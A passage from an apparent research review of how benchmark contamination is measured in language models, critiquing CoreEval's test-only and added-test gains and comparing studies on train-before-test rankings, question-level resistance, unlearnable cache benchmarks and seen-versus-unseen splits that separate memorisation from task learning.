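On SQuAD, fine-tuning on test items raised the score by 11.62 points. Fine-tuning on fresh items raised it by 10.68, so most of the gain can't be attributed to memorisation, and the difference of 0.94 is about the size of the variation between runs. On the Children's Book Test, test items produced a clearly larger gain than fresh items, but the difference was only a quarter of the total gain. On three summarisation datasets, test items and fresh items gave nearly equal scores.

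The proportions would probably be different in CoreEval. GPT-2 Large could barely answer either kind of question before fine-tuning, so it had a lot to learn from any relevant examples, and larger models tend to memorise more. Training order also matters. In this experiment the model saw the test items first and the training split last, which gave it time to forget the test items. When Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 directly on the SQuAD test split, it scored 55.73, about 14 points above the version fine-tuned on an equally large training split. CoreEval combines the two splits in the same fine-tuning, so it probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

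### Comparing models after equal task training

The other half of the argument for δ2, that models should train on the task before anyone compares them, has strong independent support. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied developers' growing habit of preparing models for the kinds of question found in benchmarks, which they call training on the test task. A developer might include question-and-answer data in pre-training, for example, or choose the mix of pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores. This is not contamination, because it requires no test items, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. But it gives an advantage to models that have had more of it.

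They tested 56 base models (models without later fine-tuning) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. To allow for differences in size and training, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to pre-train it, c is the point at which accuracy begins to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are on average at equal computing power.

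The newer models led the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, without using the test sets. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards the lead was 0.5 points on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance level by more than 10 points.

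This could have had another cause, such as fine-tuning that happened to suit older models. To check whether extra task training can produce such a lead, they fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. After further task training for both groups, the lead shrank to 0.6 points.

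They also found evidence against contamination as the main explanation. On ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead in the standard format, which takes the answer a model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to scoring answers as continuations removed the lead. If the newer models had memorised the content of the questions, they should have had some advantage in both formats, so they seem mainly to have been better at multiple choice.

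These results could explain Llama2-13B's large test-only gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the Llama 2 family with Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pre-training, and with the older Pythia models. Qwen 1.5 appeared clearly superior before all three families were trained on the task, but afterwards none did. Similarly, Llama2-13B starts lowest in CoreEval and has the largest δ1, while the two Qwen2.5 models start highest and have the smallest. A large δ1 may therefore mean little more than that a model's developers had not prepared it for this kind of question. CoreEval used instruction-tuned models rather than base models, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings for 36 instruction and chat models.

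The same group later extended the approach, now called train-before-test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

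The average τ rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after the fine-tuning, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 24 benchmarks included MRPC and RTE, two of CoreEval's five tasks. MRPC's original ranking was among those that disagreed most with the others, so its zero-shot scores, from which δ1 is calculated, may be a particularly poor guide to how models compare in general. Agreement between benchmarks does not prove that the new rankings are correct, since the fine-tuning could impose some shared bias. But Zhang and colleagues also found that base models that predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning generally scored higher afterwards, which suggests that the rankings depend on something the models already had.

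This supports using P_train instead of P_zero as the starting point when comparing models, but it doesn't show that the points added by fine-tuning on the test split come from memorisation.

Equal training also depends on having suitable training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. If P_train can vary that much, an added-test gain of 7 or 8 points is hard to interpret without a well-matched training set. CoreEval is less exposed to this problem because each of its training splits comes from the same dataset as the test. Some benchmarks, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training split, so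 δ2 cannot be computed for them in the usual way.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no training set. The model first trains on a single labelled example. It then answers each test question repeatedly and is rewarded for giving its own most common answer, so it never sees the correct answers. Changing the labelled example altered the MATH500 score by less than a point. Models trained on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that they were not just adapting to particular questions.

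This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it would be an odd baseline for measuring contamination, because it puts the test questions into the training data. An added-test gain calculated from that baseline would measure the effect of leaking the answers to a model that had already been trained on the questions.

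## Does the measure describe the model or the benchmark?

Zhao and colleagues treat resistance to contamination as a property of both models and datasets. They call δ2 "a precise measure of an LLM's resistance to data contamination", but they also use δ1 and δ2 to argue that datasets updated with CoreEval, their method for updating benchmarks, are more resistant than the originals.

### A gain belongs to a combination

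Each gain comes from training a particular model on particular items with a particular recipe. The table shows why this matters, using scores for two models on two tasks from CoreEval before and after fine-tuning on the original test split.

| Model | MRPC before | MRPC after | δ1 on MRPC | RTE before | RTE after | δ1 on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 72.47 | 83.45 | 10.98 | 75.98 | 96.86 | 20.88 |
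| Yi1.5-9B | 72.48 | 96.35 | 23.87 | 87.89 | 97.10 | 9.21 |

Llama3-8B appears more resistant than Yi1.5-9B on MRPC but less resistant on RTE. The ranking of the benchmarks also depends on the model, since MRPC appears more resistant than RTE when the researcher tests Llama3-8B but less resistant with Yi1.5-9B.

On RTE, Llama3-8B and Yi1.5-9B both finished near 97, so their gains differ almost entirely because Yi1.5-9B started higher. On MRPC, they started with about the same score, and Yi1.5-9B learned many more of the answers. The training settings may partly explain this. On MRPC, Zhao and colleagues used eight examples per weight update for Llama3-8B but only three for Yi1.5-9B, so Yi1.5-9B had nearly three times as many updates. On RTE, they used two examples per update for every model.

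To compare the resistance of models, a researcher should train them on the same items with the same recipe, allow for differences in starting score, and check that the ranking holds on several benchmarks. To compare two versions of a benchmark, the researcher should use the same models and recipe for both. The versions should also test the same skill and be equally difficult and equally well labelled. Otherwise the new version may show a smaller gain only because it is a worse test.

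### Leaking the same version or an older one

Researchers can compare versions of a benchmark in two ways. They can train and score a model on the same version, which shows how much a leak of that version would inflate scores on it. Or they can train the model on the original and score it on the update, which shows whether having seen the original helps a model on the update.

A benchmark update can succeed in one experiment and fail in the other. If someone collects and labels 1,421 new emotion posts, having memorised the old posts doesn't help a model on the new ones. But once the new posts are public, a model can memorise them just as easily.

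Ying and colleagues took ten tasks from the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a new question imitating each existing one. For instance, a question about which program is a remote Trojan became one about which program is ransomware. They then fine-tuned four models on the original test questions and answers, and scored each model on both the originals and the imitations.

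Each model had its own training settings, chosen by searching for those that performed best, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the models. The comparison between versions of the test avoids this problem, because the same fine-tuned model is tested on both. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b, fine-tuned with LoRA, on three of the tasks.

| Task | Original before | Original after | Imitation before | Imitation after |
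|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law | 57.8 | 95.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Algorithms | 2.0 | 42.2 | 2.6 | 34.0 |
| Chemical elements | 19.9 | 57.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The law result is the clearest case of memorisation, because training on the leaked questions barely helped the model answer similar new ones. The leak raised its score by 38.1 points on the original questions and by 0.8 points on the imitations, or about one question out of 117.

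On algorithms, the score on the imitations rose by 31.4 points, nearly as much as on the originals. Ying and colleagues suspect that the model took a shortcut by learning which answers are likely. If the ten possible answers were equally common, a model that had learned only this would be right about 10% of the time, but Llama2-7b reached 34.0%. Either some answers were more common than others, or the model also learned something about the problems.

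Ying and colleagues count the algorithms result as a failure of their imitation method. But if the model had become better at such problems, its score on a good new test should rise. A higher score on the updated benchmark might come from a shortcut or from a real improvement, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Which experiment did CoreEval run?

Zhao and colleagues do not say explicitly which items they trained on when they measured gains on their updated datasets, and their paper links to no code. They describe δ1 as the result of "training solely on the test set", which could mean either the original test set or the updated one. In an appendix, however, they describe the usual practice as comparing a contaminated model's performance before and after the data are updated, which suggests that they trained on the original.

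Their results suggest the same. Fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B's score on the original irony posts from 64.02 to 94.11, but on the updated posts only from 65.27 to 67.27. Since the model could learn nearly all the original labels in three passes, it should have been able to learn most of the updated ones too, if it had trained on them.

When Zhao and colleagues increased the leak from a fifth of the test split to all of it, the average gain nearly doubled on the original datasets but rose only from 6.4 to 7.6 points on the updated ones. On irony, the gain on the updated posts fell from 11.8 to 8.3, which would be a strange result for a model trained on more of those posts.

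The paper leaves unclear which items were used for training and which for scoring, but the models were probably trained on the original items and scored on the updated ones. In that case, a small gain shows that training on the original items helps a model little on the updated ones, but not that the updated dataset would resist contamination if its own items leaked into training data.

### The gains on the updated datasets

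To update a text, CoreEval uses a language model to pick out the people, places and organisations in it, then looks them up in GDELT, a database of world news events. The search covers only the period after the release of the newest open model in the study, so that the models could not have trained on the news it returns. The language model then replaces facts in the text with new ones and rewrites the sentence, keeping the original label. It checks the result against the news and the label, and rewrites the text again if it does not match both.

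For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also made a reworded version of each dataset, which changes sentence structure but keeps the facts and meaning. The table gives averages for eight models and five tasks.

| Version | Average δ1 | Average δ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Reworded | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Updated | 7.3 | 1.0 |

When the models trained on the original items, rewording alone removed about half of δ1 and three quarters of δ2. Much of the advantage from the leak evidently depended on the exact wording. New facts reduced the advantage further, and all eight models had a smaller average gain on the updated version than on the reworded one.

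The update affected the tasks in these averages very differently. The next table compares the zero-shot scores and test-only gains on the original and updated datasets, again averaged over the eight models.

| Task | Zero-shot, original | Zero-shot, updated | δ1, original | δ1, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 75.7 | 60.4 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Irony | 58.7 | 60.3 | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| Stance | 57.6 | 41.8 | 29.0 | 18.5 |
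| MRPC | 68.6 | 79.6 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| RTE | 81.4 | 81.8 | 15.1 | 5.6 |

### How a worse test can show a smaller gain

#### Wrong labels

Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. A model whose true accuracy is p will then have a measured accuracy of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

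If a fraction e of the answer key is wrong, the measured improvement is the true improvement in accuracy multiplied by 1 − 2e. When a tenth of the key is wrong, an improvement of 10 points shows up as 8. When half of it is wrong, no improvement shows up, and the benchmark looks perfectly resistant to contamination.

This applies when the model is trained on the original and tested on the update. When it is trained and tested on the same items, wrong labels have the opposite effect, because the model can memorise the wrong answers too. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74% before fine-tuning. If it then memorises all the labels, it gains 26 points, compared with 20 if every label were correct.

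Label errors probably explain little of CoreEval's result. Five researchers checked 50 randomly chosen samples and judged 94% to 97% of the labels correct, depending on the task. By the formula, errors at that rate would reduce a gain by about a tenth, but the gain on the irony task fell by more than four fifths. The answers to the imitations in Ying and colleagues' study are more doubtful, since reviewers rated only 86.7% of those sampled fully correct.

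#### Changed difficulty

The updated emotion and stance datasets seem to be considerably harder than the originals, and the updated MRPC seems easier. CoreEval's prompts may have contributed, because they include an instruction to write a "really complex and difficult" sentence, but that would not explain why MRPC became easier. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the models had already been trained on the original emotion and stance data, which would have raised their scores there.

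On the original MRPC dataset, the models gained 62% of the points still available to them, but on the update they gained only 4%. An easier test leaves less room for a gain, but that does not explain this difference, since both figures are shares of the room that was left.

Very low scores can also distort the measure, as in the chemical elements task. Many of the original questions asked which element has one more proton than another, and the imitations asked about two more. GPT-4 scored 79.9% on the originals but 15.7% on the imitations, and Llama2-7b scored only 3.1% on the imitations before the leak. After the leak, Llama2-7b's score rose by 37.2 points on the originals and fell by 2.2 on the imitations. A model that almost always fails a test is unlikely to show any advantage on it, so the imitations' apparent resistance may only reflect their difficulty.

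#### A different skill

Imitation had failed on two tasks, algorithms and abstract algebra, so Ying and colleagues tried a more drastic update for those. GPT-4 wrote open-ended questions on the same topics and also marked the answers. For example, it might turn a problem about computing a product in a particular ring (a kind of number system) into a question about the formal definition of a ring.

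Every model did worse on these questions after training on the leaked originals. Mistral-7b's score on algebra fell from 21.8% to 0.9% after LoRA fine-tuning, and Llama3-8b's score on algorithms fell from 46.7% to 21.3%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the new questions prevent overestimation and attribute the lower scores to overfitting.

The new questions gave the contaminated models no advantage. However, they require explanations, while the models learned to give short answers from the leaked items. Fine-tuning may have made the models worse at writing full explanations, which would lower their scores even if they had become better at calculating products. The drop shows that the leak did not help the models explain their answers, but it does not show that the new test measures calculation more reliably.

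Updating CoreEval's irony posts could have changed the skill they test in a subtler way. The models' average zero-shot score hardly changed, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why the gain from fine-tuning fell from 36.8 to 6.6 points. Memorisation of the original posts would explain the fall well. But if fine-tuning also taught the models how the annotators used the label "ironic", this should still have helped on a faithful update. Rewriting a joke from Twitter around recent news could easily change what makes it ironic, or remove the irony. Average scores cannot show whether the update removed only the benefit of memorisation or also stopped the posts from testing what the models had learned.

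### Comparing results question by question

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, proposed two measures that compare a model's results on individual questions. Let R(M, D) be the list of model M's results on benchmark D, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. D_S is the benchmark after an update by strategy S, and M_D is the model after training on the original benchmark. H is the share of questions on which two lists of results differ. The measures are

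Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D_S))

Resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D_S), R(M_D, D_S)).

Fidelity is high if an uncontaminated model gets the same questions right in their original and updated versions. Resistance is high if training the model on the original questions changes few of its results on the updated ones.

A total score can hide information, as an example adapted from theirs shows. A model takes an updated five-question benchmark before and after training on the original benchmark.

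| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| After the leak | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |

The gain is zero, so the benchmark looks perfectly resistant. But four of the five results have changed, and question-level resistance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. More generally, if a share u of the results change from wrong to right and a share d change from right to wrong, then

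gain = u − d, and resistance = 1 − (u + d).

A large gain therefore always means low resistance, but a small gain can occur with either high or low resistance.

#### The experiment

Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and kept the 10 for which three detection methods found no sign of contamination on any of the study's five benchmarks. The 10 models had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions), GSM8K and RepliQA (a set of questions about invented people and places).

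They tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark. Sixteen alter each question without changing its meaning, for example by substituting synonyms, translating it or reordering the answer options. The other four, including the imitation method from Ying and colleagues, use a language model to write new questions.

They contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild recipe, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive recipe, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes. The table gives average resistance under the intensive recipe for the unchanged benchmark and four of the updates. ITD combines added context with several kinds of rewording, and MPA also adds wrong answers and reorders the options.

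| Update | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.597 |
| Synonyms | 0.902 | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.742 | 0.688 |
| ITD | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.742 | 0.771 | 0.727 |
| MPA | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.803 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.880 | 0.855 | 0.691 | 0.750 | 0.959 |

No strategy was significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark on all five, though updating may still help. ITD's average was higher than the unchanged benchmark's on all five under both recipes, but not all of the differences were statistically significant, and a small improvement is hard to confirm with only ten models. Some strategies could not have passed on all five, because those that alter answer options do not apply to GSM8K or RepliQA, and Sun and colleagues tested the four that write new questions only on ARC-Challenge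 and MMLU. All four were significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark on both.

But the new questions had lower fidelity. On ARC-Challenge, questions written to test recall and understanding had a resistance of 0.976 under the intensive recipe, but a fidelity of 0.766. Replacing words with synonyms gave a resistance of 0.902 and a fidelity of 0.906. Sun and colleagues found no strategy that did well on both measures across the multiple-choice benchmarks.

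In one of their examples, an update spoils a question. The original TruthfulQA question is about the age at which "you" can vote, and it doesn't name a country. MPA added a background story set in the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. An uncontaminated model that got the original right would be marked wrong on the update, which would lower fidelity.

#### Limits of the two measures

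Low fidelity is weaker evidence against newly written questions than against reworded ones. A reworded question should usually get the same result, but two different questions on the same topic need not. Suppose a model gets 80% right on each of two equally difficult sets, and its results on matching questions are independent. The results will agree for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pairs. The imitation method's fidelity was 0.763 on ARC-Challenge and 0.696 on MMLU, which might be about right for good new questions. Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity does not prove an update is bad, and treat it as a reason for people to check the questions.

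High fidelity can also be uninformative, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong in both versions of a benchmark will have matching results. This may be why translating RepliQA into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962, alongside a resistance of 0.959. RepliQA's questions are about invented people and places, and the uncontaminated models may have been unable to answer most of them in any language.

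Resistance has a similar weakness. A model that gets 95% of the questions right both before and after the leak can have changed results on at most 10% of them, so its resistance is at least 0.9 even if the leak had a strong effect on what it remembers. Comparing resistance between benchmarks of different difficulty is therefore risky. Some results would also change after fine-tuning on unrelated data, especially where the model had given two answers almost equal probability. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on unrelated questions with the same recipe, would show how many changes to expect without a leak.

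Despite these problems, question-level results are more informative than δ1. If CoreEval's results were available for each post, one could check whether the updated irony posts that models got right were mostly rewrites of originals they had also got right.

### Benchmarks that models could use but not learn

If no model could learn a benchmark's items, the gain would be zero for every model and fine-tuning recipe, so resistance would be a property of the benchmark alone. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* argues that researchers should release benchmarks in a form that models cannot learn.

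The proposal relies on the cache that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, builds as it reads a question. The cache holds sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token, and the model uses them while writing the answer. The benchmark's makers would publish this cache and one further internal state instead of the question's text, along with the answers as ordinary text. A model could continue from the cache to produce an answer, but someone who scraped the files could not train on them in the usual way, because that requires the question's tokens.

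Reconstructing the question from the cache would have to be impractical, and a model would have to give roughly the same answers from the cache as from the text, which is close to what Sun and colleagues call fidelity. The cache would also have to be convertible for use by other models, since each model represents text differently. The paper suggests encoding the benchmark with one or more widely used models and calculating a conversion for each new model.

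None of these is certain. Researchers have already reconstructed text from the caches of models with an older form of attention, although the attack works much less well on many newer models. Conversion may introduce errors, which could make a model score badly. The files are also large. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 50 gigabytes for Llama-2 7B. By the paper's estimate, compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes.

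The paper's definition of unlearnable is also too weak for this purpose. It requires that training on the released data "fail to improve the model's generalized performance". Pure memorisation meets that condition, because it raises the benchmark score without making the model better at anything else. A stricter definition would use the test-only gain and require that no training on the released files raises the score on them.

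The proposed format might not meet the stricter definition. A cheating developer could probably keep the published cache fixed and adjust the model's weights until it continued from the cache to the published answer. This would be harder to do by accident than training on scraped text, so the format might still prevent most unintended contamination. The paper's main text reports no attempt to train on the released form. The obvious test is to fine-tune several models on the caches and answers, using a range of recipes, and measure δ1 each time. A clear rise in any run would show that the benchmark is learnable, but a small gain from a single model and recipe would be very weak evidence that it isn't.

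## How much of the gain is memorisation, and how much is learning the task?

The test-only gain combines memorisation with task learning. To separate them, a researcher can train the model on a random half of the test items and score it on both halves before and after training. Memorised answers should help only on the half used for training (the seen items), whereas task learning should help about equally on that half and the other half (the unseen items).

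With S for the score on seen items and U for the score on unseen ones,

task learning = U_after − U_before

memorisation = (S_after − S_before) − (U_after − U_before).

Suppose a model starts at 70% on both halves of the emotion benchmark. After training on 710 of the posts, it scores 95% on those and 78% on the other 711. Its score on the seen posts has risen by 25 points, of which 8 are task learning and 17 are memorisation.

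Task learning in this sense includes any improvement that carries over to new items, even if it comes from a shortcut such as favouring common answers. Ying and colleagues suspected this shortcut in their algorithms task. The design needs only one fine-tuned model, while the control with fresh items needs two.

### What the formula assumes

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same formula to study how the Pythia family of open models memorised text during pre-training. They define memorisation as the effect that training on an item has on the model's ability to predict it. Measuring this exactly would require a copy of the model trained the same way but without the item. The formula instead uses the unseen items, and assumes that if the model had not trained on the seen items, its score on them would have changed by as much as its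 score on the unseen ones. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

If the split is random, a researcher could ignore the scores from before fine-tuning and subtract U_after from S_after. Lesci and colleagues show that this estimate is also unbiased, but it is usually noisier because one half may happen to be easier than the other.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which limits this measure as it does δ2. If a model learns the task well enough to answer 90% of new items, memorisation can add at most 10 points, even if the model can recite every item it has seen.

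Related items can also distort the result if they fall in different halves. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models for studying memorisation, with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Its developers inserted each benchmark item into the pre-training text a random number of times, from 0 to 256. One of the benchmarks was WinoGrande, which contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. When the models had trained on one sentence of a pair, they did worse on the other than on other unseen items, presumably because they gave the memorised answer. If a split puts the two sentences in opposite halves, the unseen score falls and the formula overstates memorisation. Close copies with the same answer would have the opposite effect. Keeping related items in the same half avoids both problems.

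### The design's origin

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) introduced the split to measure the effects of leaks during pre-training. They pre-trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from a benchmark, including half of the test items. They then fine-tuned it on the benchmark's training set. Because they split the test at random, they needed to compare the halves only after training.

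They measured memorisation by hiding the labels before fine-tuning and comparing how often BERT filled them in correctly for seen and unseen items. They measured what they call exploitation by comparing BERT's accuracy on the seen and unseen halves after fine-tuning.

The two measures often disagreed. On SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale, 200 copies of the data gave about 60 points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than 1. When the leaked data appeared only in the first third of pre-training, exploitation reached 17 points, higher than memorisation. BERT could therefore memorise labels with almost no gain in score, and could also benefit from labels that it failed to fill in when tested directly.

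The formula's excess on seen items corresponds to exploitation. If it is zero, the leaked answers did not raise the score, but the model may still have stored them.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, used the split but reversed the order of training. They first fine-tuned each model on 660 questions from GSM8K's training split, then on 660 of its 1,319 test questions, mixing in the same 1,840 general examples both times. Since the models had already practised the task, they had less of it left to learn from the leaked questions. For Llama-2-7B, the average chance of solving a test question, leaked or unleaked, rose from about 22% to 54%. In samples of 50 answers per question, answers to leaked questions clustered around the model's most probable answer, while answers to unleaked questions varied much more. This suggests that the model was largely reciting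 memorised answers to the leaked questions.

### Three models on murder mysteries

Spiesberger and colleagues provide the most useful figures for fine-tuning. They split the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR into a seen half and an unseen half of 125 each. Each mystery is a long story with two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, made up of 500 exact copies of the seen mysteries (four of each) and 9,500 ordinary instruction examples. The table shows accuracy before fine-tuning and after ten passes over the data, averaged over 20 answers per question.

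| Model | Seen before | Seen after | Unseen before | Unseen after | Task learning | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.9 | 75.5 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 1.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 99.2 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 14.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.5 | 100.0 | 55.1 | 75.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 |

About 29 of the 44 points Qwen3-8B gained on seen items, or two thirds, came from memorisation. The share was 95% for Olmo-3-7B and 55% for Qwen3.5-9B. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B already scored 4.2 points higher on the seen half of the test set than on the unseen half, so comparing only the final scores would have put its memorisation at 33.6 points.

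Fine-tuning raised Olmo-3-7B's score on the seen mysteries by 26 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 45. Memorisation accounts for about 24 points of each gain, and task learning accounts for the rest. The total gain therefore makes Olmo-3-7B look much more resistant than Qwen3.5-9B because Qwen3.5-9B learned more of the task. However, Qwen3.5-9B reached 100%, so it may have memorised more than its score could show.

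#### A check on the method

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 10,000 ordinary examples without any mysteries. There was nothing to memorise in these runs, so the formula should give about zero. After ten passes it gives 1.4 points for Olmo-3-7B, −2.8 for Qwen3-8B and −1.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. These errors are small compared with the 24 to 29 points in the table.

The same runs show that some of the "task learning" came from ordinary training rather than from the mysteries. After ordinary training, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 7.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 8.2 for Qwen3.5-9B. These were base models, and they may simply have become better at following instructions. Subtracting the gain from ordinary training leaves 6.6 points from training on other mysteries for Qwen3-8B, 11.7 for Qwen3.5-9B and almost none for Olmo-3-7B.

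Olmo-3-7B's figure is less certain than it looks. Its accuracy on unseen mysteries had risen by 5.7 points after five passes, but most of that gain had disappeared by the tenth. In the run without mysteries, its accuracy also fell between the fifth and tenth passes, from 57.4% to 51.0%. With only 125 mysteries in each half and a model near chance, it is hard to detect a gain of a few points from learning the task.

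### Training on rewritten mysteries

In another set of runs, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced the exact copies with rewritten versions. Each MuSR mystery comes from a logic tree, a structured list of the facts that point to or away from each suspect. The researchers changed some facts that did not affect the solution and had a language model write a new story from the altered tree. The answer and the reasoning needed to find it stayed the same. They made four versions of each seen mystery and tested the models on the originals.

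| Model | Rise on seen mysteries | Rise on unseen mysteries | Excess on seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 19.5 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.2 | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.1 | 19.6 | 2.5 |

For the two Qwen models, the excess is no larger than the errors in the runs without mysteries, so by the formula they learned the task and memorised almost nothing. Yet training on the rewritten stories, which a search for exact test items would have missed, raised scores on unseen mysteries at least as much as ordinary training and training on exact copies did, within the margin of error.

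The formula counts this gain as task learning because it extends to new items, but the improvement may be very narrow. All 250 mysteries come from the same kind of logic tree, with branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts. A model could learn what to look for in these trees without getting better at solving other mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", where the gain extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

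Their evidence that the gain stops there is limited. On the detective puzzles, where Olmo 3's near-chance scores made the comparison weak, Qwen3-8B improved modestly after training on rewritten mysteries. For programming, the gain clearly went further. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, on rewritten solutions to half of the MBPP problems. Its accuracy rose by 8.7 points on those problems, by 7.2 on the other half, and by 11.7 on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half but by only 2.4 on the unseen half, and did not help on HumanEval. (Their introduction also compares rises of 17 and 9 points on MBPP, but both are for seen problems, the first from exact copies and the second from rewritten ones.)

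Seeing several different solutions to a problem may have taught the model more about programming than seeing the same solution repeatedly. But rewriting does not always have this effect. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten puzzles either barely changed the scores or lowered them. In *Hubble*, models whose pre-training data included paraphrases of MMLU questions still failed to answer the original questions.

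No sharp boundary separates memorising from learning here. A model can learn one story word for word, the solution to one mystery, the pattern behind all 250 mysteries, or how to weigh evidence in general. The formula puts the boundary between the seen items and the rest of the benchmark. Testing on a related benchmark would put it between this benchmark and the related one, so much of the gain on unseen mysteries would count as inflated too.

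### Leaks during pre-training

The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues contaminated with copies of MATH are close to pure memorisation. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of copies, and each copy included the worked solutions. The copies replaced an equal amount of ordinary web text, so every model of a given size trained on the same amount of text.

These contamination levels were high. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, and the smallest model trained on about 680 million, so 100 copies of the test set made up roughly a fifth of its training text. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2%.

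All 5,000 test problems went into the training text, leaving none unseen for comparison, so Schaeffer and colleagues used their two altered versions of the test, one reworded and one with new numbers. The uncontaminated models scored between 0% and 0.04% on these versions, or at most about two problems out of 5,000. Models trained on up to 316 copies of the test did no better, although those trained on 316 copies could reproduce many of the original solutions.

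This shows that the models had not learned to solve such problems reliably, but a small improvement could have gone undetected, because a model gets no credit for a solution that is only partly right. A memorised answer can also mislead a model when only the numbers have changed, as it did with the WinoGrande twins. But the reworded problems had the same answers as the originals, so a model that had linked the answers to the content of the problems should have got some of them right.

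*Hubble* gives a similar result for larger models and other kinds of test. A single copy of an item was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). On unseen items, accuracy mostly matched that of models trained without any test items, though it rose slightly on PopQA and in some settings on HellaSwag, and fell on WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that a handful of test examples scattered through pre-training are too few to teach a model the task.

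Fine-tuning puts the test examples close together at the end of training, and the Qwen models learned something from them. The gain after fine-tuning may therefore include task learning that an accidental leak in pre-training would not produce.

### How much of the rise is spurious?

Treating a small gain as evidence of resistance assumes that the rise in score is spurious. Nearly all of the gain was spurious for the small models trained on MATH, but little more than half was for Qwen3.5-9B. In another experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, almost none of the gain was spurious.

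In that experiment, Olmo 3 Instruct was fine-tuned on exact copies of half of each of three benchmarks. The paper gives only one starting score per benchmark, so memorisation in this table is the difference between the scores on the trained and untrained halves after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Before | Seen after | Unseen after | Task learning | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
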